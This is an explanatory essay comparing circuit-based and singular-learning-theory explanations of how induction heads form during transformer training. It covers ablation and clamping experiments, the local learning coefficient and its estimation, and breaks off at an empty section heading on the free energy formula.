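# Geometric and circuit explanations of the same learning transition in neural networks

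## Induction heads, loss landscapes and the two explanations

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models, that lets the model continue text that repeats itself. If an unusual surname has come up once in a passage, a model with working induction heads can complete it when its first syllable appears again, even if the name never occurred in the training data. Small transformers acquire this ability over a short stretch of training, and researchers explain the change in two ways. Some give a circuit explanation, in which they identify the working parts of the network, say what each one computes and check this by interfering with them. Others give a geometric explanation, in which they use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, to describe how the shape of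 the loss around the network's weights changes during training.

Geometric and circuit researchers study much the same networks. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose a two-layer model for their geometric work so that they could compare their results with earlier circuit research on that architecture. How the two explanations bear on each other remains unsettled.

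### Transformers, training and the loss

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each position, and every layer computes something from that list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) describe it in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* as a shared workspace through which the components pass information to one another.

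Two kinds of component write to the residual stream: attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to put on each earlier one and brings in a weighted mixture of the information stored there. An MLP works on one position at a time. Because every contribution is added to the total, a researcher can isolate what a single head contributed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this additivity as one of the main reasons transformers are well suited to this kind of analysis. Pythia-1B, the model that Ji and colleagues study, has 144 heads and MLPs in total. The smallest standard transformers that develop induction heads have two layers of attention heads and no MLPs.

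Each component's computation depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. Hoogland and colleagues' language model has about three million weights, which start at random values. During training, a program runs the model on a batch of text and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that came next. The program then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. This is gradient descent, and training repeats the step many thousands of times. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and much of the evidence on induction heads comes from comparing them.

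Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the obstacle to understanding neural networks is their complexity. They point out that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient.

The loss landscape is a way to picture training. If a model had only two weights, one could run east–west on a map and the other north–south, with the loss as the height of the ground. Gradient descent would then be a walk downhill. A real model has millions of weights, so its landscape has millions of horizontal directions and can't be visualised, but the definition is the same. Each setting of the weights is a point, and the height at that point is the model's loss with those weights.

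For a given architecture and source of text, the model moves across a loss landscape that stays fixed throughout training. When researchers report that the geometry changed between two checkpoints, they mean that the landscape has a different shape around the later position than around the earlier one.

### What an induction head does

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...", which a model with induction heads will tend to continue with "sat on the mat". A model might also continue it this way because it learned from its training data that cats often sit on mats. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens, where general knowledge of English doesn't help. In the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed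 the current one in the first copy and raises that token's probability.

The induction circuit finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It consists of two attention heads in different layers. The previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it, and the induction head uses those records to find the position just after the earlier occurrence and copy the token there.

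The change can make words in ordinary prose easier or harder to predict. Olsson and colleagues ran checkpoints from before and after the change on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The model became much better at predicting the last piece of the name in "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", since "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The second result is good evidence that the model had begun to copy from the passage, because a general improvement in its English would not have made a new name less likely.

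Olsson and colleagues tracked when the ability appears by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference measures how much the model gains from the extra text, which they call in-context learning. In models with more than one layer, the gain was below 0.15 nats (the usual unit of loss) early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the larger models was perhaps one or two per cent of the whole run and produced a small bump in the overall loss curve. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, never showed this rise. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports an even clearer case in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, where the loss dropped suddenly to almost nothing as induction circuits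 formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent.

The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each one, and they describe the link between induction heads and in-context learning in these models as mainly correlational.

### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that together carry out a particular computation. Circuits are easy to propose, so researchers test them by intervening on the network. The most common intervention is ablation, in which they remove one component's output, or replace it with an average value, and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, all in small models, and found that in the models without MLPs, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads.

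The result of an ablation depends on when in training it is done. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, cutting the direct link between the first-layer heads and the output of the trained network lowered accuracy by 0.01 points. The same cut mattered at earlier checkpoints, so those heads had once contributed directly to the answer and later stopped doing so. Ablation can also miss a component's contribution. Ji and colleagues note that when several components share a role, removing any one of them may have little effect because the others compensate.

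### Degeneracy

The geometric account relies instead on how the loss responds to small changes in a trained network's weights. Changes in some directions raise the loss immediately, while changes in others have no effect. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a function that depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The data therefore determine only the sum, and the loss landscape has a flat-bottomed trench instead of a bowl.

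Degeneracy is the presence of directions in which the weights can change while the loss stays the same or nearly so. It comes in degrees, since the loss may be perfectly flat along a direction or rise so gently that small steps barely increase it. The local learning coefficient (LLC) summarizes degeneracy in one number, which is lower where the loss landscape is more degenerate.

Hoogland and colleagues offer a plausible example from a second transformer, which they trained on a regression problem. Late in training, many of the weights in its final normalisation step went to zero. The output then no longer depended on many other weights, and they conjecture that this partly explains why the estimated LLC fell so far. If so, degeneracy is related to how simple a solution the network has found, which makes it interesting to people who study mechanisms. Ji and colleagues compare the circuit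 to the wiring of a machine, and say the LLC measures how far the machine's parts can move without changing what it does.

### Two uses of "phase transition"

Both literatures call the arrival of induction a phase transition or phase change, which causes some confusion because the term has a strict meaning in physics. There, a phase transition, such as water turning to vapour, is a jump that appears only in the combined behaviour of an enormous number of parts, even though the underlying laws are smooth. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) applies this strict sense to grokking, in which a neural network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples. It looks for two separate optimal states whose ranking switches at a definite point, so that the average state jumps from one to the other.

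Most writers on language models use the term more loosely. Olsson and colleagues say their phase change is "perhaps analogous" to ice melting, but don't develop the analogy. Barez and colleagues use the term for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous or that behaviour and structure change together.

Singular learning theory has its own precise definition of a transition, which applies to Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to all weight settings and updates them as data come in, and most of the probability can move quite suddenly from one region of the loss landscape to another. Gradient descent follows a single setting of the weights, so Hoogland and colleagues treat the Bayesian picture as an analogy that guides their method.

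Only the loose sense can safely be applied to induction heads, and even "sudden" needs qualifying. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction-like and their combined effect produced the sharp change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes an attempt to trace induction heads to the training examples that most influenced them. Those examples were spread evenly across training rather than clustered around the jump, and the heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95 per cent of the examples in the critical window. A burst of special data therefore did not trigger the change.

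### What there is to explain

Philosophers call a fact that needs explaining an explanandum, and one object can have several. For example, a physiologist explains how a heart pumps blood by describing its chambers, valves and muscle, while an embryologist explains how the heart formed. Both explanations are causal, but even a perfect account of the valves would not explain how the heart formed.

Induction also raises several different questions. Someone may want to know how a trained model continues repeated text, why training produced an induction circuit rather than another solution, or why the circuit emerged when it did. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) study the timing in a simplified setting in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, and find that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Another question is which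 heads perform induction. In the three models of roughly a billion parameters covered by *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the ability appeared early, but the heads responsible for it changed over the rest of training, and some of the dominant ones lost the induction pattern altogether. In these models, explaining why the ability arrived would not explain why a particular head has it at the end.

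Evidence for an explanation of one phenomenon does not automatically support an explanation of another. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that ablation, here removing an induction head from a finished model, can show that the model depends on the head at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

### The question, and why it matters for detection

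The two accounts of what looks like one event might answer different questions, describe one process at different levels, or be rivals, of which at most one gives the real explanation. Researchers describe the relationship in different ways. Simon and colleagues hope that the study of circuits will be the biology of deep learning and the theory of training its physics, which suggests a division of labour. Timaeus, a research organisation that develops the geometric approach, calls its method top-down and circuit research more bottom-up. It also holds that the data and architecture determine the landscape, that the landscape and the optimiser determine the course of learning, and that the course of learning determines which algorithms the model ends up with. This causal claim is much stronger than a division of labour. Hoogland and colleagues use the word "drives" in their title, but in their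 discussion they leave the causal link to future work.

The answer matters to anyone who hopes to notice new abilities as they form. Circuit analysis is slow because researchers do it by hand, one task at a time, and they need some idea of what they are looking for. A program can estimate the LLC at every checkpoint without knowing what to look for. *Developmental Interpretability* sets out a research agenda, based on singular learning theory, for building tools that would detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. If a change in geometry and the formation of a mechanism are the same event, such tools have a sound basis. If the two merely tend to coincide, the geometry can still give useful warning, but it does not cause the mechanism to form and the warning will sometimes be wrong.

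Hoogland and colleagues matched most of the stages they found in the LLC curve to changes inside the model, but they found no significant change for the last stage of their language model. They also expect only large developments to appear in the curve, so a dangerous but narrow skill might not show up. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have mostly used the LLC to detect transitions after training and match them to known events, and that nobody has yet shown it can predict a transition in advance.

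Results from a related measure are somewhat encouraging. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked how strongly the loss responds to changes along the directions in a model's activations that encode a given concept, such as a word's part of speech. For 11 of 12 concepts in one model and 9 of 12 in a larger one, the first peak in this response came before the steepest improvement in reading the concept from the activations. But the method measures the geometry of activations rather than weights, and researchers must choose the concepts beforehand. It could therefore give early warning of an ability that someone already had in mind, but warning of an ability nobody had thought of would have to come from the geometry of the weights alone.

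## How the circuit account explains the transition

A circuit account of the transition has to explain both what the finished heads compute and why they form so quickly during training. Researchers understand the finished circuit very well in small models. They also have a good explanation of why it forms suddenly, though most of the evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks.

### The finished circuit, step by step

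At every position, an attention head uses its weights to compute three vectors (lists of numbers) from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at each position so far and gives more attention to the positions that match better. It then mixes the values from those positions in proportion to the attention and adds the result to the residual stream.

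Given the text "green door near green", with each word as one token, a model with an induction circuit will predict "door" next.

The previous-token head is in an early layer and acts at every position. At position 2, it attends to position 1 and adds a record of "green" to the residual stream. The record occupies different directions from those that encode position 2's own token, so position 2 carries both "door" and the information that "green" came before it. Similarly, position 3 gets a record of "door" and position 4 gets a record of "near".

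The induction head, in a later layer, computes its query from the current token and its keys from these records. At position 4, the query encodes "green". The only key that encodes "green" is at position 2, so the head attends there. It doesn't attend to the first "green", because position 1 holds no record of an earlier "green".

The head computes its value from position 2's own token, "door". Its output raises the logit of "door", which is the raw score the model converts into a probability. The same weights would work for almost any other pair of words.

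A single ordinary attention layer can't do this. Muşat and colleagues point out that the token to copy and the repeated token share no information at the start, so a head in an earlier layer has to move some information before a later head can find a match.

In small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues could read the mechanism directly from the weights. They multiplied together the matrices that link a previous-token head to a later head's keys, and found that the result favours matches between identical tokens. They also published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research that tested the textbook description of both heads. Scherlis replaced the attention of real heads with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss survived. Exact previous-token attention preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. A simple matching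 rule preserved only about 65 per cent of the induction head's contribution, and a rule that also matched on the two preceding tokens preserved another 10 per cent.

### Scores for following the circuit through training

To see when the circuit forms, researchers calculate a few scores at every checkpoint. A head's previous-token score is the average attention each position gives to the position before it, measured on ordinary text. A head that attends only to the previous token scores 1.

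The prefix-matching score measures the attention pattern of an induction head. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a simple version. They take n random tokens, usually 50, and repeat the sequence once. If α(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, the score is

(1/n) × the sum of α(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n.

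Position i − n holds the earlier copy of the current token, and position i − n + 1 holds the token that followed it. In "green door near green", the corresponding entry is the attention from position 4 to position 2.

Both of these scores are computed for single heads, while the in-context-learning score is computed for the whole model. It is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so a larger drop in loss makes it more negative.

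None of these measures is enough alone. A high prefix-matching score shows which token a head attends to but not what the head does with it. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its probability. They therefore also use a copying score, which measures whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

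After the transition, the in-context-learning score is about the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better everywhere, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score compares only later tokens. The score is therefore a poor measure of how capable a model is, though it is a good sign that the transition has happened.

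The choice of score can also affect when the transition appears to happen. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy at recalling the repeated token rises slightly later than the prefix-matching score. Accuracy counts only the model's top prediction, so it does not change if the correct token climbs from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second. Researchers studying the geometric account rely on the same measurements. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes work that tracked the circuit with prefix-matching and in-context-learning scores.

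### What the original study established

The same group had already discovered induction heads and worked out how they function in a two-layer model. In the 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues asked whether these heads account for most in-context learning in transformers generally. They studied 34 models: small ones of one to six layers, with and without MLPs; a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters; and some with a modified architecture. They had 200 checkpoints of each small model.

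Besides the rise in in-context learning and the bump in the loss, they found that the overall direction of training changed. They recorded each checkpoint's loss on each of the same 10,000 tokens and reduced these losses to two dimensions, so that training traced a path on a plane. The path turned sharply in the window when induction heads formed, except in the ordinary one-layer model. A second dataset gave the same result. The learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the window in the small models. However, no scheduled change in the training settings coincides with the transition.

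The timing could still be a coincidence, so the experimenters changed the architecture to make induction easier. In the modified models, each key is a learned mixture of the keys at its own position and the previous one. A single head can then match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did go through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence than the correlation, because changing what the circuit needs changed whether and when the ability appeared. It is also the kind of evidence that Barez and colleagues ask for when they separate the effect of a circuit's formation from its role in a finished model.

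The ablations measure what the heads contribute once they exist. Olsson and colleagues ran each model twice, first recording all the attention patterns, then setting one head's output to zero while keeping those patterns fixed. With the patterns fixed, the logits of a model without MLPs are almost exactly a sum of contributions from separate heads, so the result is easy to interpret. However, the method misses the main effect of a previous-token head, which is to shape the keys of a later head, because freezing the attention patterns leaves that effect in place.

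Ablation results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP that relies on it for something unrelated, and an MLP that uses two heads may work well enough with one. In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one induction head had the opposite of the usual effect on in-context learning, and the paper does not explain why. Olsson and colleagues therefore treat these results as suggestive and draw a firm conclusion only for small attention-only models.

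They had no ablations for the largest models, because the compute required grows faster than the number of parameters. They did find individual heads that copy random sequences and also do something more abstract. One attends to the matching word when the model translates between English, French and German. Another, tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", puts about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do a lot in large models, but they don't measure how much.

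Olsson and colleagues also name the most serious alternative explanation, which is that the model learns during this window to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are only one of several mechanisms that result. Induction heads would then form at the same time as the whole improvement but cause only part of it. The ablations make this unlikely in small models, but it remains possible in large models, which have room for many more combinations of heads.

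### Why the change is abrupt

Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, yet a circuit can appear suddenly. The usual explanation is that its parts are useful only together. Improving the previous-token head hardly lowers the loss while the induction head can't use the records, and vice versa, so each part receives only a weak gradient until the other has begun to work.

A calculation with two numbers shows how this produces a sudden change. Let a and b be the strengths of two parts of a circuit, and suppose that the answer is right when their product is 1. The loss is

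½ (1 − ab)².

With very small steps, gradient descent increases a at the rate (1 − ab)b and b at the rate (1 − ab)a. Start both at 0.01. At first a grows at a rate of only about 0.01, because b is so small, and b grows slowly for the same reason. As both increase, each speeds up the other. The two stay equal, so their product p follows the equation

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p),

whose solution is an S-shaped curve. The product reaches 0.1 at time 3.5, one half at time 4.6 and 0.9 at time 5.7. In the first 3.5 units of time the loss falls only from 0.50 to about 0.41. In the next 2.2 it falls almost to zero.

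If b is held at 1 from the beginning, the rate of change of a becomes 1 − a. This rate is largest at the start, so a rises without a plateau and reaches one half at time 0.68.

In this toy model, the unit of time is arbitrary and nobody measured a and b in a network, while a real attention head has thousands of weights. But the model shows that a smooth rule can produce a long plateau and then a sudden drop without any special event to trigger it. If the parts of a real circuit delay one another in this way, supplying some of them ready-made should make the others learn early and smoothly, which experiments can test.

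### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues carried out this test in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. Their method, called clamping, starts at the first step of training. It replaces some of the network's internal values with the ones a finished part would produce, while gradient descent trains the rest of the network. Most earlier work had intervened only on finished networks or on checkpoints from ordinary training runs.

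The network had two attention layers and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give the matching label. The experimenters assigned labels at random in every sequence, so memorising which label went with which character did not help. The network first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 per cent accuracy, and stayed at that level for some time before the induction circuit formed.

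Singh and colleagues then clamped different parts of the circuit and compared the loss curves:

| Held fixed from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying in the induction head | Much sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
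| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The plateau mostly disappeared when the network had to learn only copying or only matching, and the abrupt change returned when it had to learn several things together. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: the first layer, which attends to the previous token and copies it forward; the match between query and key in the induction head; and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier explanations focused on the first two because researchers assumed that copying the label was easy.

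This experiment is the circuit account's best evidence about how the circuit forms, because the experimenters changed the learning process and observed the consequence. However, they gave the second layer cleaner inputs than it would get in ordinary training, and they judged by eye whether a curve was smooth. The network was also tiny by the standards of language models, and they say only that the interaction "may explain" the transition.

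The same experiments show that the circuit involves more than a pair of heads. All eight heads in the second layer came to behave like induction heads to some degree. The network was 98 per cent accurate with only the strongest of these heads, and equally accurate with only the other seven. Three heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, and each could supply at least one of the strong induction heads. The extra second-layer heads did help during training. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head active, it learned the task later.

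Muşat and colleagues proved a compatible result. They simplified the architecture, assumed that all weights start at zero, and showed that training can then change the network in only 19 independent ways, whatever its size. Three of these make up the induction circuit. When they trained only those three, the circuit formed slightly faster than usual.

Under some further assumptions, the three parts always form in the same order. The output forms first, because even an untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the context, which includes the right answer. Matching forms second, using the faint trace of each item that an untrained first layer passes to that item's label. Previous-token attention forms last, and it forms quickly because everything that depends on it is already in place. The finished circuit computes in the reverse order, so the order of a mechanism's steps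 is a poor guide to the order in which training builds them.

### Which data make the heads form

If the subcircuits are real, different changes to the data should delay different subcircuits, and Singh and colleagues found that they do. Using more classes of character slowed only matching, while using more labels slowed only copying. Either change delayed the whole transition, so one could not have told from the full network's loss curve which subcircuit was responsible.

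Aoyama and colleagues looked for similar regularities in models trained on ordinary text. They found that the number of training updates before induction heads appear is well approximated by

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Converted into tokens, the predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed values, for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The size of the model made no significant difference.

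They then asked what the text must be like for induction heads to form, and found that two properties mattered most, which they call frequency and reliability. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, frequency is how often A appears again, and reliability is how often B follows it when it does. They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, and found a clear boundary between the models that developed induction heads and those that didn't. Reliability counted for more than twice as much as frequency. Copying the token that came next last time helps a model only when that token is likely to come next again. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 the heads formed, but with the values swapped they did not, although both texts contain the same number of completed repetitions.

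Even very frequent and reliable repetition failed to produce heads with the usual attention pattern when each token in the underlying text was independent of the one before, though some other measures showed partial induction. Near the boundary, the heads formed only when the text, like natural language, had a few very common words and had groups of words that behave alike.

These results seem to conflict with the proof by Muşat and colleagues, in which a longer context delays the circuit. Aoyama and colleagues found that in ordinary text, the circuit formed after fewer updates when sequences were longer. Discussing a similar disagreement with another study, they suggest that length has several effects. Longer sequences put more tokens into each update and contain more repetitions, but they also make the right token harder to find. In an artificial task with one relevant pair, extra length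 mainly adds distractions. This explanation seems right, and it means that a law for when the circuit forms in one kind of data may fail in another.

Other researchers have since added or removed particular training text to speed up or suppress the circuit.

### Circuits that form in several phases

A model can't solve every in-context problem by copying. If a prompt lists some countries with their capitals and then names a new country, the prompt doesn't contain the answer. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version of this problem. They trained a small transformer on three tasks that assigned different labels to the same items. Each prompt contained four labelled examples from one task, followed by another item to label.

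Accuracy rose in three jumps, each with its own pattern of attention. At first both layers attended only to the item in question. The model's weights stored that item's label under each task, but the model could not identify which task applied, so it was right 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Next, the first layer began to attend to the labels in the examples without linking them to their items, and accuracy reached about 75 per cent. Minegishi and colleagues show why this helps in a simpler case with two tasks and no repeated labels. If one of the two candidate labels already appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the other candidate must be correct. Finally, the first layer joined each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the second layer used these pairs to identify the task, which brought accuracy to 100 per cent.

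When there is a single task and the answer is always in the context, a model in the same set-up learns the ordinary induction circuit in a single jump. So the number of phases depends on the task, and partial solutions can work well enough to keep the model at a plateau for a while.

When Minegishi and colleagues gave the model several heads per layer, the jumps in accuracy became much less apparent. Their measures of attention still changed abruptly, because different heads were settling into different circuits in parallel. This result weakens any argument that a smooth loss curve means little is happening inside the network.

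### What the account leaves open

The clamping experiments explain why the induction circuit forms suddenly once training has begun to build it, but not why training builds that circuit in the first place. The experimenters had to know the finished mechanism to decide which values to hold fixed, and a different mechanism would have needed different clamps.

In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another way to continue repeated text. An early head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. A later head moves that position forward by one and attends there. On "green door near green" this also gives "door". The models in their own study couldn't use this method, because their residual streams carry no information about position. Where an architecture allows both methods, neither has an obvious advantage in loss on repeated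 text. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the general point that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and therefore behave differently on new data.

The account also does not predict which heads will take part. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, in which any of three pairs of heads could form the circuit. Which pair formed it did not depend simply on which had the largest initial weights. In larger models, the heads involved can also change after the circuit has formed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that the two most selective induction heads in one model, OLMoE, had scores of 165 and 156 when the circuit formed, and 3 and 1 at the end of training.

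To explain why training settles on one solution rather than another, a theory would have to compare whole regions of the loss landscape, including ones the network never enters. Olsson and colleagues wrote that the phase change must correspond to "some very large feature in the loss landscape", but they did not look for it. Hoogland and colleagues later looked for it, and divided the training of a similar two-layer model into five stages.

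## How the geometric account explains the transition

In the geometric account, learning moves a network from one region of the loss landscape to another, each described by its lowest loss and its LLC. Watanabe proved how a Bayesian learner balances these two quantities as data accumulate. Hoogland and colleagues used this theorem as a guide to ordinary training. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints of a small language model and marked the start of a new stage wherever the estimate levelled off.

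### Defining the LLC

Take a local minimum of the loss, meaning a setting of the weights that no small change can improve, and draw a ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings inside the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks too. The LLC, written λ, is the exponent that determines how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant. At some minima the formula has an extra factor, a power of log(1/ε), but the exponent matters much more.

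Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The weights with loss within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). The LLC is the exponent of ε, which here is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the interval for w² tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, but the interval for w⁴ only about threefold, from 0.63 to 0.2. With a lower LLC, a larger share of the low-loss weights remains as ε shrinks.

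With two weights, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)², the weights with loss below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip's width is proportional to ε^(1/2) and its length does not depend on ε, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss were u² + v², these weights would form a disc of area πε, and the LLC would be 1. The LLC is lower for the first loss because the weights can move along the line without changing the loss.

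More generally, if the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, the LLC is d/2, and each direction that has no effect on the loss lowers the LLC by 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues therefore compare the LLC to a count of the parameters a model effectively uses. However, the LLC is not always a sum of separate contributions from each direction. For example, a loss of u²v⁴ has an LLC of 1/4.

The LLC depends on how fast the low-loss region shrinks as ε falls, not on how steep the loss is. The interval where 100w² is below ε is ten times narrower than the interval for w², but both shrink at the same rate, so both LLCs are 1/2. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing the LLC as the breadth of a basin. Second derivatives, the usual measure of curvature, can also be the same for losses with different LLCs. At the origin, they are all zero for both u⁴ + v⁴ and u²v⁴, but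 the LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) also interpret the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss weights each time the tolerance halves. A solution with a higher LLC is more complex in this sense, but only relative to a particular architecture. They illustrate this with a model that has a single weight, w, between 0 and 1, and outputs w⁸ times the identity function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The identity function, at w = 1, has an LLC of 1/2, while the lookup table, at w = 0, has an LLC of only 1/16, even though it is the more complicated function by any ordinary standard. Lau and colleagues think this example is contrived and that the weights of real networks behave more like source code, but they leave open whether a low LLC means a simple algorithm in real networks.

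### Estimating it in a network

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of three million dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the point of interest, w*, and calculate

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

Here n is the number of training examples and β is a setting known as the inverse temperature. The probability of sampling a particular w is proportional to

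exp(−nβ L(w) − ½γ |w − w*|²),

where L is the loss and γ sets how strongly the sampler favours weights close to w*. In the example with loss w² and γ = 0, the samples follow a bell curve on which the average of w² is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, as it should. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4.

To draw the samples, a program starts at w* and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move downhill on a batch of data, a pull back towards w* and some random noise. The method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and its settings affect the estimate:

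| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The sampler does not settle, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors inflate the estimate or make it diverge |
| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | The only cost is time |
| Pull towards w* (γ) | The sampler can escape to weights with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative | The pull overwhelms the effect of the loss |
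| nβ | The samples lie well above the minimum, so the estimate is coarse | The sampler needs tiny steps and long runs |

Some of these failures, such as a negative estimate, are easy to spot, but others are not. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports tests on the LLCs of single attention heads, a refinement that *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduced. When the step size was too large, the standard sampler could return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning, whereas a modified sampler failed outright.

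The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which have many layers but no non-linear steps. These are the most realistic networks whose true values are known, and Lau and colleagues recovered those values accurately in networks of up to 100 million weights. They have not proved that the pull towards w* leaves the answer unchanged, but they conjecture that it does under suitable conditions. The true values for ordinary networks are unknown, so the researchers compare estimates between similar models and rely little on any single estimate.

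Those tests also used very different settings from the language-model study. Lau and colleagues ran 10,000 to 50,000 steps, with γ at 1 and nβ between about 9,000 and 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 separate chains of 200 steps for their language model, with γ at 100 and nβ at 21.7. They chose a low nβ because higher values require smaller steps, larger batches and longer chains.

The formulas imply that, with nβ at 21.7, an estimate of 10 means the sampled weights have an average loss 0.46 nats above the starting point. This increase is about as large as the whole gain from context that Olsson and colleagues measured after the transition, whereas the LLC is defined in terms of vanishingly small increases. The strong pull toward the starting point also makes the estimate depend on steepness. A direction in which the loss is w² contributes about 0.15 and one in which it is 100w² contributes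 0.49, although both should contribute 0.5. Hoogland and colleagues used the same settings at every checkpoint, so they can still compare checkpoints, but a change in their curve could partly reflect a change in steepness, which the LLC as defined ignores.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. For example, in the toy circuit from the last section, with loss ½(1 − ab)², a and b are both close to zero during the long plateau. Raising both lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. The plateau is therefore near a saddle point, where the LLC is undefined.

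The estimator still returns a number at such a point because the formula can be evaluated at any weights. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints violate the theoretical conditions and find it surprising that the method works at all. One would expect the sampler to drift toward lower loss, but with a strong enough pull back toward the checkpoint, they got stable estimates throughout training. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, also got sensible results while training much smaller networks, though with a badly chosen step size their sampler sometimes dropped into a different, lower-loss solution.

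Nobody has a theory of what the estimator measures away from a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues speculate that it might give the LLC of a function other than the loss, one with a critical point at the current weights. Until someone works this out, it is safer to treat the curve as a measure of how much the loss rises under a standard random disturbance. The curve still describes the shape of the landscape, but the theorems about the LLC don't automatically apply to it.

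### The free energy formula

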